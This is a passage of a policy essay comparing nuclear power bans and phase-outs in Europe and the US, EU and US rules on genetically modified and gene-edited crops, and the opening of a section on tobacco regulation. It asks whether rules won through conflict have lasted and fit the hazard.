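Austria's ban has lasted longest, although it began with a close vote. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, held a referendum in which voters decided on November 5, 1978 whether to start up a finished plant at Zwentendorf. He hinted that he might resign if he lost, which probably led some conservatives to vote against a plant they would otherwise have accepted. The no side won with 50.5%. Kreisky stayed in office, and in December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power stations.

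Few groups had reason to fight the ban. The loss on Zwentendorf fell entirely on public bodies, according to a court ruling published by JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, and Austria had plenty of hydropower. In 1999 parliament put the ban into constitutional law, which takes a two-thirds majority to change. The *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999) forbids building fission plants to produce energy and starting up existing ones. The constitutional committee, with members from five parties, had backed it unanimously, as the Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999) records.

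The agreement still holds. In April 2026 the Nationalrat (2026), the lower house, voted unanimously to continue the anti-nuclear course and apply it to small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in factories. On December 1, Norbert Hofer, a former minister from the far-right FPÖ who now speaks for a reactor company, asked that new designs be exempted (News.at, *Ex-FPÖ-Minister Hofer für Änderung von Atomsperrgesetz*, 2026). The FPÖ (2026) replied the same day that this was Hofer's private opinion and that the party stood by its anti-nuclear course.

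Italians have voted against nuclear power twice, each time within two years of a major accident. The 1987 referendum left reactors legal but removed provisions that helped the government build them, such as its power to overrule local authorities on sites. The government took the result as a mandate to leave nuclear power, and the last two plants closed in 1990. A later government tried to return to it, but in June 2011, 94% of voters rejected new reactors, as World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) recounts.

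Giorgia Meloni's government has now secured a law that prepares Italy's return to nuclear power. The Chamber of Deputies passed it by 155 votes to 86 in June 2026, and the Senate by 81 to 51 in September. The law approves no plant or site. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the government has 12 months to write the detailed rules. Italy's exit has lasted 36 years in practice, but parliament no longer supports it.

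Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot involved phasing it out. The option with the most votes, nearly 39%, called for retiring plants as they aged and increasing public ownership. According to EBSCO's *Sweden and nuclear power*, parliament took the result to mean an exit by 2010, though none of the options included that date. Two reactors at Barsebäck closed in 1999 and 2005 (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026). In 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow replacements for the remaining ten (Eco-Business). A vote in November 2023 removed the limit of ten and the requirement to build at existing sites.

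Swedish politicians now mostly compete over who will build more reactors. Both candidates for prime minister in September 2026 favored new ones, according to B.T.'s *Svenske statsministerkandidater taler varmt om mere atomkraft* (2026). The Centre Party, which led the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s, in November joined a government whose program continues the expansion, according to Tigerstedt's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026). The state has also bought into a company that plans reactors at Ringhals. In June a Swedish government inquiry (2026) proposed compensating owners whose reactors close because of political decisions. That would make another phase-out more expensive.

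In 2003 a coalition of liberals, socialists and Greens in Belgium passed a law that banned new reactors and limited the seven existing ones to 40 years of operation. Parliament extended the lives of two of them in 2013 and 2015. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government negotiated ten more years for the two newest. In May 2025 parliament repealed the law by a large majority. Three reactors had already closed, and two more closed after the repeal, which left two running. The government is now trying to buy all seven, including the closed ones, and its talks with the owner, the French company Engie, have a deadline of December 12, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a takeover if the talks fail, The Brussels Times reported in October.

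Other countries are moving the same way. The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift a ban on new plants, though News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) notes that voters will have the final say. In Spain, which had planned to close its reactors, conservative parties that favor nuclear power won the general election on November 29. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) cautions that energy was not the deciding issue.

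### The United States

American opponents fought one plant at a time, mostly through hearings and courts. In 1971, in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental harm before licensing a reactor. Opponents could then challenge each review. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 occupiers in 1977, but one of the two planned reactors still opened in 1990. At Shoreham, on Long Island, Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The utility spent about $6 billion on the plant and agreed in 1989 to close it before it had operated commercially.

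Some states restricted nuclear power, though Congress never banned it. California's 1976 law bars the state from approving new plants until the federal government has approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their high-level waste. Legislators passed it as a milder alternative to a ballot measure, which voters then rejected by about two to one. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state could regulate nuclear power on economic grounds. The federal government still has no permanent repository for this waste, so the law has effectively banned new plants for about half a century. Other states have repealed similar laws, including Wisconsin in 2016 and Montana in 2021.

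Police arrested about 1,900 people at a 1981 blockade of Diablo Canyon, California's largest plant, but the plant opened anyway. In 2016 its owner agreed with environmental groups and labor unions to close it by 2025. The deal had the industry's consent and a plan for replacing the power, much as advocates of broad coalitions recommend. It lasted until 2022, when the legislature, worried about blackouts, voted to keep the plant open until 2030, by 69 to 3 in the Assembly and 31 to 1 in the Senate.

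Congress now supports nuclear power by wide margins. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cuts the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for licensing reviews and directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work faster. It passed the House by 393 to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. The public is more divided. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favored more nuclear plants, up from 53% and 37% in 2020, so the gap between the parties barely changed.

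### How open and how strong the state is

Protesters in different countries shared many fears but got very different results. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, explained this by comparing how open and how strong the state was in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. A state is open if new groups can easily influence policy, for example because it has several competitive parties or a legislature independent of the executive. It is strong if it can carry out its decisions, which is easier when power is centralized, the government controls investment and the courts rarely interfere.

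| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Sweden: protesters gained access, and policy changed | United States: protesters gained access, and policy stalled |
| **Closed** | France: protesters gained little, and the government built its reactors | West Germany: protesters gained little access, and policy stalled |

Kitschelt argued that these features also shaped tactics. In open states, opponents lobbied, sued and campaigned in referendums. In closed ones, they occupied sites, fought the police and had more reason to found new parties such as the Greens. Confrontation may therefore depend on how a state treats its critics as well as on what campaigners choose. If so, simply comparing hostile and polite campaigns could mislead, because the hostile ones would more often have faced governments that had already refused to listen.

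The theory has only one country in each cell, so any other difference between the four could also explain the results. It is also better at explaining differences between countries than changes within them. Sweden's institutions did not change enough between 1980 and 2010 to account for its reversal. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl. It found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and whether the movement's goal was viable. Which mattered most depended on what the movement wanted.

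### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975. This collapse came before the first Seabrook occupation in 1976 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so neither can have caused it, though the accident did make recovery harder. Campaigners and their critics both tend to credit protest with ending the nuclear boom, but the US dates don't fit that explanation well.

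Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the collapse. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it in a decade. After the 1973 oil shock, growth dropped to roughly 2% or 3%. At 2.5% a year, demand that a utility in 1973 expected to double by 1983 would have grown by only 28%. Many utilities canceled reactors they had already ordered, and some canceled coal plants too.

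Construction costs were also rising, partly because companies moved quickly to larger designs and regulators kept adding requirements. High interest rates made every delay more expensive. For the $4 billion plant in the earlier example, a two-year delay would add about $670 million of debt at 8% interest and about $1.3 billion at 15%, a rate that some borrowers faced in the early 1980s.

Protesters added to these costs through lawsuits that caused delays and public pressure that led to stricter requirements, but their share is hard to measure. France gives a partial comparison, since it faced the same oil shock and also had large protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. Its state-owned utility, which had government backing, still built more than 50 reactors, partly because it had cheap finance and a standard design and partly because opponents had few ways to challenge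 it in court.

Opposition had its clearest effects at particular plants. Zwentendorf and Shoreham were fully built and their owners wanted to run them, so costs and demand cannot fully explain why they stayed closed. By contrast, Germany's 2002 law banned new reactors when no German utility had ordered one since the early 1980s, so that part of the law was easy to keep.

### Did the rules fit the hazard?

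Opponents of nuclear power worried mainly about accidents, waste and weapons. An accident can make a whole region uninhabitable, as Chernobyl did. About 160,000 people left their homes after Fukushima. Some waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Civilian programs can also help a country make a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

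Measured by deaths, however, nuclear power is among the safest sources of electricity. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear. The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, nearly all of the latter caused by the evacuation. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths vary widely. If the true number were 60,000, near the top of the range, nuclear power would have caused about 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than a quarter of the figure for gas.

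What replaced the closed reactors therefore matters a great deal. In a working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power plant data and a machine learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if Germany had kept its reactors. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from 1,100 additional deaths a year from the air pollution caused by burning more coal, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

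The published version, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. It concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. If an accident would cost €200 billion, slightly more than Japan's government estimated for Fukushima in 2016, the closures would pay for themselves only if they prevented an accident with a yearly probability of 1.5% to 4%. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years, which implies a probability of about 0.1% a year for ten reactors. Even if a German accident cost ten times as much, the closures would cost more than they saved.

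The coalition that passed the 2002 law also passed generous subsidies for renewable energy, and wind and solar have since replaced far more electricity than the reactors produced. Campaigners can reasonably reply that if anti-nuclear politics helped win those subsidies, an estimate of the closures alone leaves out a benefit of the campaign. But Germany could have kept the reactors, built the wind farms and closed coal plants sooner. The phase-out removed a small risk of a terrible accident but caused a steady, less visible loss of life.

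The rules addressed the other two fears, waste and weapons, unevenly. Closing a reactor stops it from producing more waste but does nothing about existing waste, for which Germany has yet to choose a site. California's condition is better targeted, because it ends once there is a place to put the waste. The German law closed power reactors but not the uranium enrichment plant at Gronau, whose technology is more useful for making bombs. The plant belongs to Urenco, in which two German utilities hold shares they no longer need. In November 2026 the German government was seeking a stake in the company, apparently partly for military purposes, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026).

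### The four tests

| Place | Rule | Durability | Party division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Phase-out law of 2002, restored in 2011 | Weakened after eight years, then completed in 2023 | Divided, then nearly united in 2011, now divided again |
| Austria | Ban of 1978 | In force after 48 years | Divided before the referendum, united since |
| Italy | No formal ban after 1987, then the 2011 vote against new plants | No plants since 1990, but a 2026 law prepares a return | Divided in 2026 |
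| Sweden | Phase-out policy of 1980 | Overturned in 2010 after two closures | Divided in 2010, now mostly agreed on expansion |
| Belgium | Phase-out law of 2003 | Repealed in 2025, after three closures | Large majority for repeal |
| California | Condition on new plants, 1976 | About 50 years | Large majorities of legislators kept Diablo Canyon open in 2022 |

Conflict produced binding rules, and some lasted for decades, but their survival didn't reliably depend on how campaigners won them. Austria's ban has lasted even though it came from a bitter, nearly tied vote, while the negotiated agreement to close Diablo Canyon collapsed within six years. Rules survived best where they were easy to keep, either because the country had other sources of power or because nobody wanted to build reactors. Energy shortages did more to end them than changes in party control, since in Sweden and Belgium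 former opponents of nuclear power eventually joined its supporters. The closures were poorly targeted at reducing harm wherever coal replaced nuclear power, though a campaigner who cares most about rare disasters can still defend them.

Utilities' board minutes and loan documents from the 1970s would provide better evidence on the effect of protest. They could show whether companies canceled reactors because of weak demand, expensive credit or expected lawsuits. Researchers could then compare proposed sites with similar costs but different levels of opposition. For the German case, the most useful evidence on whether Merkel would have reversed course without the Greens' rise would be cabinet papers and private polls from March 2011.

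The dispute over targeting is partly about facts and partly about values. Better measurements of coal pollution could make the estimate of deaths more precise, but they would not settle how much extra a voter should pay to avoid a disaster that empties a region. The durability of nuclear bans will soon be tested again. Swiss voters will decide whether to keep their ban, and Austria's parties will have to decide whether their country's ban should cover small reactors if neighboring countries begin to run them safely.

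## Do rules won by conflict fit the hazard? Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, mainly soybeans, maize and cotton that survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. European campaigners largely succeeded in keeping GM crops off farms and supermarket shelves. The laws they won have lasted longer than most nuclear phase-outs, but critics have argued for decades that the laws restrict the wrong plants.

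### How Monsanto became the villain

In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". That autumn the first GM soybeans reached European ports. Monsanto, an American company, sold the beans and the weedkiller they resisted. American traders mixed GM beans with ordinary ones, so European food companies could not easily avoid them and shoppers could not tell what they were eating. Europeans had come to distrust official promises about food because of BSE, though the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

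Greenpeace tried to stop ships carrying GM soybeans, consumer groups demanded labels, and small farmers objected to buying patented seed. Members of the Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, destroyed GM rice at a research station in Montpellier in June 1999. A month later the head of Greenpeace UK and 27 other activists cut down GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. Few of the protests were large. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, which helped make it the public face of the technology. Its chief executive told a Greenpeace conference in 1999 that the company had antagonized more people than it had persuaded.

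Supermarkets gave way before governments did. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, said in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and by the spring of 1999 all the major British supermarkets had made similar promises. They gave up little, since they could buy ordinary soybeans elsewhere. Shoppers had not always objected to GM food. Since 1996, two of the same chains had sold about 1.8 million cans of a GM tomato paste that was clearly labeled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. Foods made with Monsanto's soybeans had no such label and were not noticeably cheaper.

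All three of the skeptics' checks reduce the credit the campaign deserves. BSE was an outside shock, conventional crops were a good substitute, and a few governments could hold up approvals for the whole European Union. The campaigners' contribution was to direct a general distrust of food regulators at one product and one company. The coalition suing over the latest EU law gives a similar account in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, which attributes the near absence of GM crops from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market.

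### From a halt on approvals to permanent law

The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no statute imposed the halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing.

A 2001 EU directive required a risk assessment for every GM crop, monitoring after its release, and a new application after at most ten years. Two 2003 regulations require companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and to label food in which they exceed 0.9%, even if refining has removed all the altered DNA. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label. Europe has therefore kept importing millions of tons of GM soybeans a year for its livestock, while its own farmers grow almost none.

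The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six countries had banned approved crops without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and the 2001 and 2003 laws stayed in force.

Governments kept disagreeing over each application, so in 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without proving harm. Within months, 17 countries and four regions had opted out. In 2018 farmers in the EU grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, nearly all of it in Spain, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

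### Two barley plants with the same mutation

Plant breeders altered DNA long before genetic engineering. In mutation breeding, they expose seeds to radiation or chemicals that cause random mutations, then grow the seeds and keep the few useful plants. Gene editing, usually with a tool called CRISPR, changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species.

Barley resists mildew when a gene called *Mlo* is broken. Suppose two breeders each produce a barley plant that lacks the same five DNA letters in this gene. One soaked thousands of seeds in a chemical and searched the survivors for a resistant plant, while the other used CRISPR.

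The 2001 directive exempts older mutation techniques because they have a long safety record. In 2018, in a case brought by the Confédération paysanne and others, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption does not cover techniques developed since the directive. A breeder who uses an older technique can therefore sell seed after the ordinary tests for any new variety, while a breeder who uses a newer one needs a GMO authorization, a monitoring plan and labels. If the authorization costs €10 million and the barley would earn €1 million a year for eight years, the second breeder will give up.

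The two plants carry the same DNA change, and no test can show which method produced it in each. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the EU's network of GMO laboratories, which found that identical DNA sequences cannot be separated by origin. The chemically treated plant, which is exempt from the rules, probably began with far more unintended mutations, although repeated crossing removes most of them. If unintended changes are the hazard, the exempt plant is the riskier of the two.

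One can defend the ruling as caution, because breeders have decades of experience with mutation breeding and much less with CRISPR, which can make many precise changes at once. But that argument weakens with every year that edited crops elsewhere cause no harm.

The EU regulates genetically modified crops by process, meaning that the method used to make a plant determines which rules apply. The alternative is to regulate by product, based on the plant's characteristics. Canada comes close to this because it reviews any plant with a novel trait, however the breeder obtained it. AI regulators face the same choice between a process rule, such as a threshold based on the computing power used in training, and a product rule, such as a threshold based on what a model can do.

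Scientific academies have mostly favored regulation by product. The US National Academies reviewed about 900 publications for a 2016 report and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. The report recommended that regulators look at a plant's new traits instead of the method used to produce them. Germany's Leopoldina academy made a similar case for edited plants in 2019. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, lists the continued lack of a path for edited farm animals and microorganisms as a limit of the EU's recent reform.

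### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

That reform creates two categories for plants made by targeted mutation or by inserting genes from species that could interbreed with them. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. A targeted mutation may involve swapping or inserting up to 20 DNA letters or deleting any number, with at most three such changes in each protein-coding sequence. A plant may have at most 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have 120. Once officials verify that a plant meets the criteria, it is exempt from risk assessment, tracing and food labeling, though its seed must carry a label. Category 2 plants stay under the GMO laws, and governments may still ban their cultivation. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay entirely under those laws.

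The law passed narrowly in April 2026, when 18 of the 27 governments, representing 66.59% of the EU's population, voted for it, according to Inf’OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs NTGs*. The threshold was 65%, so the law would have failed if one supporting country the size of Sweden had abstained. The minutes of the Council of the EU show that Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained.

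In the European Parliament, opponents needed a majority of all members to change the text at its second reading. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, reports that no amendment won that majority, though some came close, and that Parliament's president declared the text approved on June 17. HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* gives the roll call on one amendment, which failed by 269 votes to 357. Among those who voted, 95% of the Left group, 87% of the Greens and 68% of the Socialists supported it, while most conservatives and liberals opposed it. The far right split, with 85% of Europe of Sovereign Nations in favor and 78% of the Patriots against.

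The Patriots' speaker said the group still opposed GMOs but considered edited plants "entirely different". Parliament as a whole seems to make a similar distinction. Later in 2026 it objected, by 460 votes to 189, to renewing the authorization of an older type of GM maize (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*). Such objections do not bind the European Commission, but the size of the majority suggests that hostility to the original GM crops has outlasted the campaign by more than two decades.

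The law entered into force on July 16, 2026 but applies only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the edited barley is still legally a GMO. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to annul the law and that a German association of organic breeders has sued in the EU's General Court. Neither case suspends the law by itself.

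From 2028 the two barley plants will face nearly the same rules, except that organic farmers may grow only the chemically mutated one. The old inconsistency remains for plants that tolerate a weedkiller. European farmers already grow sunflowers and rapeseed made tolerant by mutation breeding, which need no GMO authorization. An edited plant with an identical change would fall into category 2. Legislators feared resistant weeds and heavier spraying, but they acknowledge in the same text that these problems can occur "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning, both plants should face the same controls.

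In a statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026), Hungary objected that the categories count DNA changes and ignore the plant's new properties. The objection is sound, because changing one DNA letter can make a plant survive a weedkiller, while 20 other changes may have no noticeable effect. Austria added that nobody had given a scientific reason for the numerical limits. The limits are easy for officials to check, but they are only a rough guide to risk.

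England went further in 2023 with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act. It covers plants and vertebrate animals whose altered DNA could have come from traditional breeding, though only the rules for plants have taken effect, in November 2025. The act has no numerical limits, no exclusion for herbicide tolerance and no requirement to label food. A Conservative government passed it, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 wrote the regulations to implement it. The act has therefore survived a change of government, which the EU law has not yet faced. Scotland and Wales kept the older rules. England may have to change its rules, because Britain agreed in 2025 to seek a food trade deal that would commit it to follow many EU rules.

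### What campaigners mean by the hazard

Many campaigners worry at least as much about who controls seeds as about whether food is safe. Bayer (which bought Monsanto in 2018), Syngenta and Corteva have long promoted the idea of deciding plants' regulatory status by their genetic characteristics, as AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) notes. Meunier expects those three and two other companies to hold the patents on most deregulated plants. Farmers also fear lawsuits if pollen carries a patented trait into their fields. Socialist members of the European Parliament proposed requiring patent holders to prove intentional use, according to Agence Europe's *S&D Group in European Parliament submits its amendments*, but the proposal failed along with the other amendments.

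GMO approval is a poor remedy for corporate control of seed, although the fear of that control is reasonable, since a few companies sell most of the world's commercial seed. An application can cost €10 million, which a company the size of Bayer can pay but a family seed business cannot, so expensive approvals protect the largest firms from competition. Limits on patents would address the problem directly. Parliament asked for them in 2024, with support from across the political groups, but the final law offers a voluntary code of conduct, an expert group and a promise to assess the effects. ARCHE NOAH's *NGT Vote* (2026), a statement from an Austrian group that preserves old crop varieties, calls the result a failure "to draw a clear line against corporate control over genetic resources". The campaigners kept GMO approval for a quarter of a century but did not win patent limits, the demand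 that best addressed the corporate control they feared.

Opponents of GM crops have better evidence on herbicides. Charles Benbrook estimated in 2012 that herbicide-tolerant crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use since 1996, while insect-resistant crops had saved 56 million kilograms of insecticide. Weeds that survive glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller, have since become a serious problem. But a 2014 review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had on average reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%, with larger benefits from insect-resistant crops. These findings support regulating herbicide-tolerant crops, however they are bred, but give little support to treating all GM crops alike.

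Consent is different because it doesn't depend on proof of harm. Some people care how their food was bred, much as others care how laying hens are kept, and a label gives them that information. The 2003 labeling rule is therefore the best targeted of the EU's GM laws, despite its exception for meat and milk. It has also created groups that defend it. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the Austrian trade body for food sold as GM-free, welcomed Slovakia's lawsuit against the EU regulation on new genomic techniques, partly because most gene-edited food will no longer carry a label under that regulation (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, 2026). GMWatch counts more than 350 food companies from 16 countries that want to keep labels on gene-edited food.

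### Vermont's label and the law that overrode it

American campaigners concentrated on labels. Opponents of a 2012 California ballot measure that would have required them, mostly seed and food companies, spent about $46 million and won with 51% of the vote. Measures in Washington, Colorado and Oregon also failed, Oregon's by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

Vermont's legislature passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food in 2014, by 28 to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House. Several large food companies decided to label their products nationwide because separate packaging for one small state would have cost more. They also pressed Congress for a single national rule. Vermont's law took effect on July 1, 2016, and 28 days later President Obama signed a federal law that preempted it.

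A Republican and a Democratic senator negotiated the federal law, which passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. It requires companies to disclose GM ingredients but lets them use a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Agriculture Department's 2018 rules exempted refined sugar and oil without detectable modified DNA. The law has survived three changes of president, as advocates of broad coalitions would expect. But it gave shoppers less information than Vermont's label did, which fits Culpepper's warning about what industry will accept.

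Vermont briefly required labels on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared surveys there with surveys in the rest of the country and estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%. Food companies had expected the labels to frighten people, but being able to choose may have reassured some shoppers.

Opinion on GM food barely split along party lines. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods. Politicians gave voters few cues, because administrations of both parties had promoted biotechnology and farm-state members of both defended it. Opponents' main target was Monsanto, a company identified with neither party, and suspicion of it appealed to both environmentalists and religious people who dislike tampering with nature. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who belonged to the legal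 team that won a large verdict against Monsanto in 2018, joined a Republican cabinet in 2025.

The issue's low profile may explain this lack of sorting as much as the campaigners' choices do. Most Americans had heard little about GM food, and it decided no national election. If one party's presidential candidate had made labels a campaign promise, the other party's voters might have turned against them.

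### Golden Rice

The campaign harmed some people far from Europe. Golden Rice has added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make infections more deadly. The International Rice Research Institute, which developed the Philippine variety, estimates that the deficiency affects about one in five children in the country's poorest communities.

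Activists destroyed a test field of Golden Rice in the Philippines in 2013. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to end its opposition. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for farming, but Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a GM eggplant. It cited scientific disagreement about their safety and the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of certainty should not delay protection against serious harm. The government appealed to the Supreme Court.

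The campaigners' case against corporate control is weak for Golden Rice, because Syngenta had licensed the technology without royalties to small farmers in developing countries. MASIPAG's members have a better argument that the crop could contaminate the varieties they save and exchange. Opponents also deserve only part of the blame for the delay. The first version, announced in 2000, produced too little beta-carotene, and the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that disappointing yields had held back the Philippine variety more than protest had. Opponents are harder to defend on the delay after 2021, because a court stopped farmers from planting an approved crop in a case where the children who might have benefited had no say.

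### The four tests, and evidence that would change minds

| Rule | Durability | Fit with the hazard | Party division |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws of 2001 and 2003 | Still in force for crops with genes from unrelated species | Poor for food safety, good for consumer choice | Opposition to GM crops still crosses party lines |
| EU rules applied to edited plants, 2018 | Due to end for most of these plants in July 2028 | Poor, since identical plants face different rules | A court decided |
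| EU law of 2026 | Untested | Better, except on herbicide tolerance | Mostly left against right, with the far right split |
| England's act of 2023 | Survived one change of government | Good for food safety, weak on herbicides and choice | Both main parties have carried it forward |
| Vermont's label | 28 days | Good for consumer choice | Large majorities in favor |
| US disclosure law of 2016 | Survived three changes of president | Partial, since companies can use codes | Negotiated by both parties |

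Conflict over genetically modified crops produced durable rules in Europe, and the original campaign did not tie the issue to one party. The rules were weaker in how well they fit the hazard, because a campaign against a whole technology tends to get a law about that technology, even when its members care about patents, herbicides or choice.

Researchers could test part of the dispute by collecting edited plants and mutation-bred plants with similar traits, concealing which method produced each, and asking assessors to look for unexpected changes in nutrients, toxins or growth. If such changes appeared in 5% of the mutation-bred plants, the study would need about 1,050 plants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 8% among the edited ones. If the study found no difference, there would be little safety case for separate approval, while a clear difference would support Austria's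 objection.

The European Commission's first report on the new law is due three to seven years after the first decision under it, and a full evaluation two to three years after that. Because most edited food will carry no label, nobody will be able to compare the health of people who eat it with that of people who don't. Seed prices and the number of independent breeders would show whether the fears about patents were justified, if officials start recording both before 2028. No measurement can settle how much weight to give to people who simply want to know how their food was bred.

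## Can hostility to an industry avoid dividing the parties? Tobacco

By the late 1990s American campaigners had made the cigarette industry one of the least trusted in the country. They accused companies by name of lying about a deadly product and recruiting children to use it. Yet 23 Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats when the Senate voted in 2009 to put tobacco under federal regulation. Tobacco is probably the best American evidence that campaigners can attack an industry without the issue becoming one party's cause. But the parties did divide over some tobacco rules, and few technologies are as plainly harmful as cigarettes.

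### How the companies became the opponent

Early local campaigns focused more on smoke than on tobacco companies. From the 1970s, groups of nonsmokers asked towns and counties to restrict smoking in restaurants, workplaces and public buildings. Berkeley, California, passed one of the first such ordinances in 1977, and hundreds of communities had followed by the early 1990s. Cigarette makers struggled to fight so many local campaigns at once, so they asked state legislatures for weak laws that would preempt the local ones. In 1994 Philip Morris backed a California ballot measure to replace strict local ordinances with a looser statewide rule. Voters rejected it by about 71% to 29%.

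That same year the companies' conduct became a national story. On April 14 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Weeks later newspapers began to publish internal papers from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, which a paralegal named Merrell Williams had secretly copied. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Cigarette packs had carried health warnings since 1966, so the danger was already well known. The papers gave campaigners evidence of deceit, and with it the identifiable wrongdoers that Gamson thought a sense of injustice requires.

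When individual smokers sued, juries usually sided with the companies because the smokers had chosen to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued instead to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people. The companies' usual defense was much weaker in this case because the state had not chosen to smoke. More than 40 states eventually sued, under attorneys general of both parties. Minnesota's case forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

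The federal Justice Department added a racketeering suit in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public and ordered them to publish corrections. According to *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020), the companies won changes to key parts of the wording on appeal, and the statements did not reach newspapers and television until November 2017. In a 2019 survey, smokers who had seen several of the statements were more likely to intend to quit but no more likely to have tried.

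### Advertising against an industry

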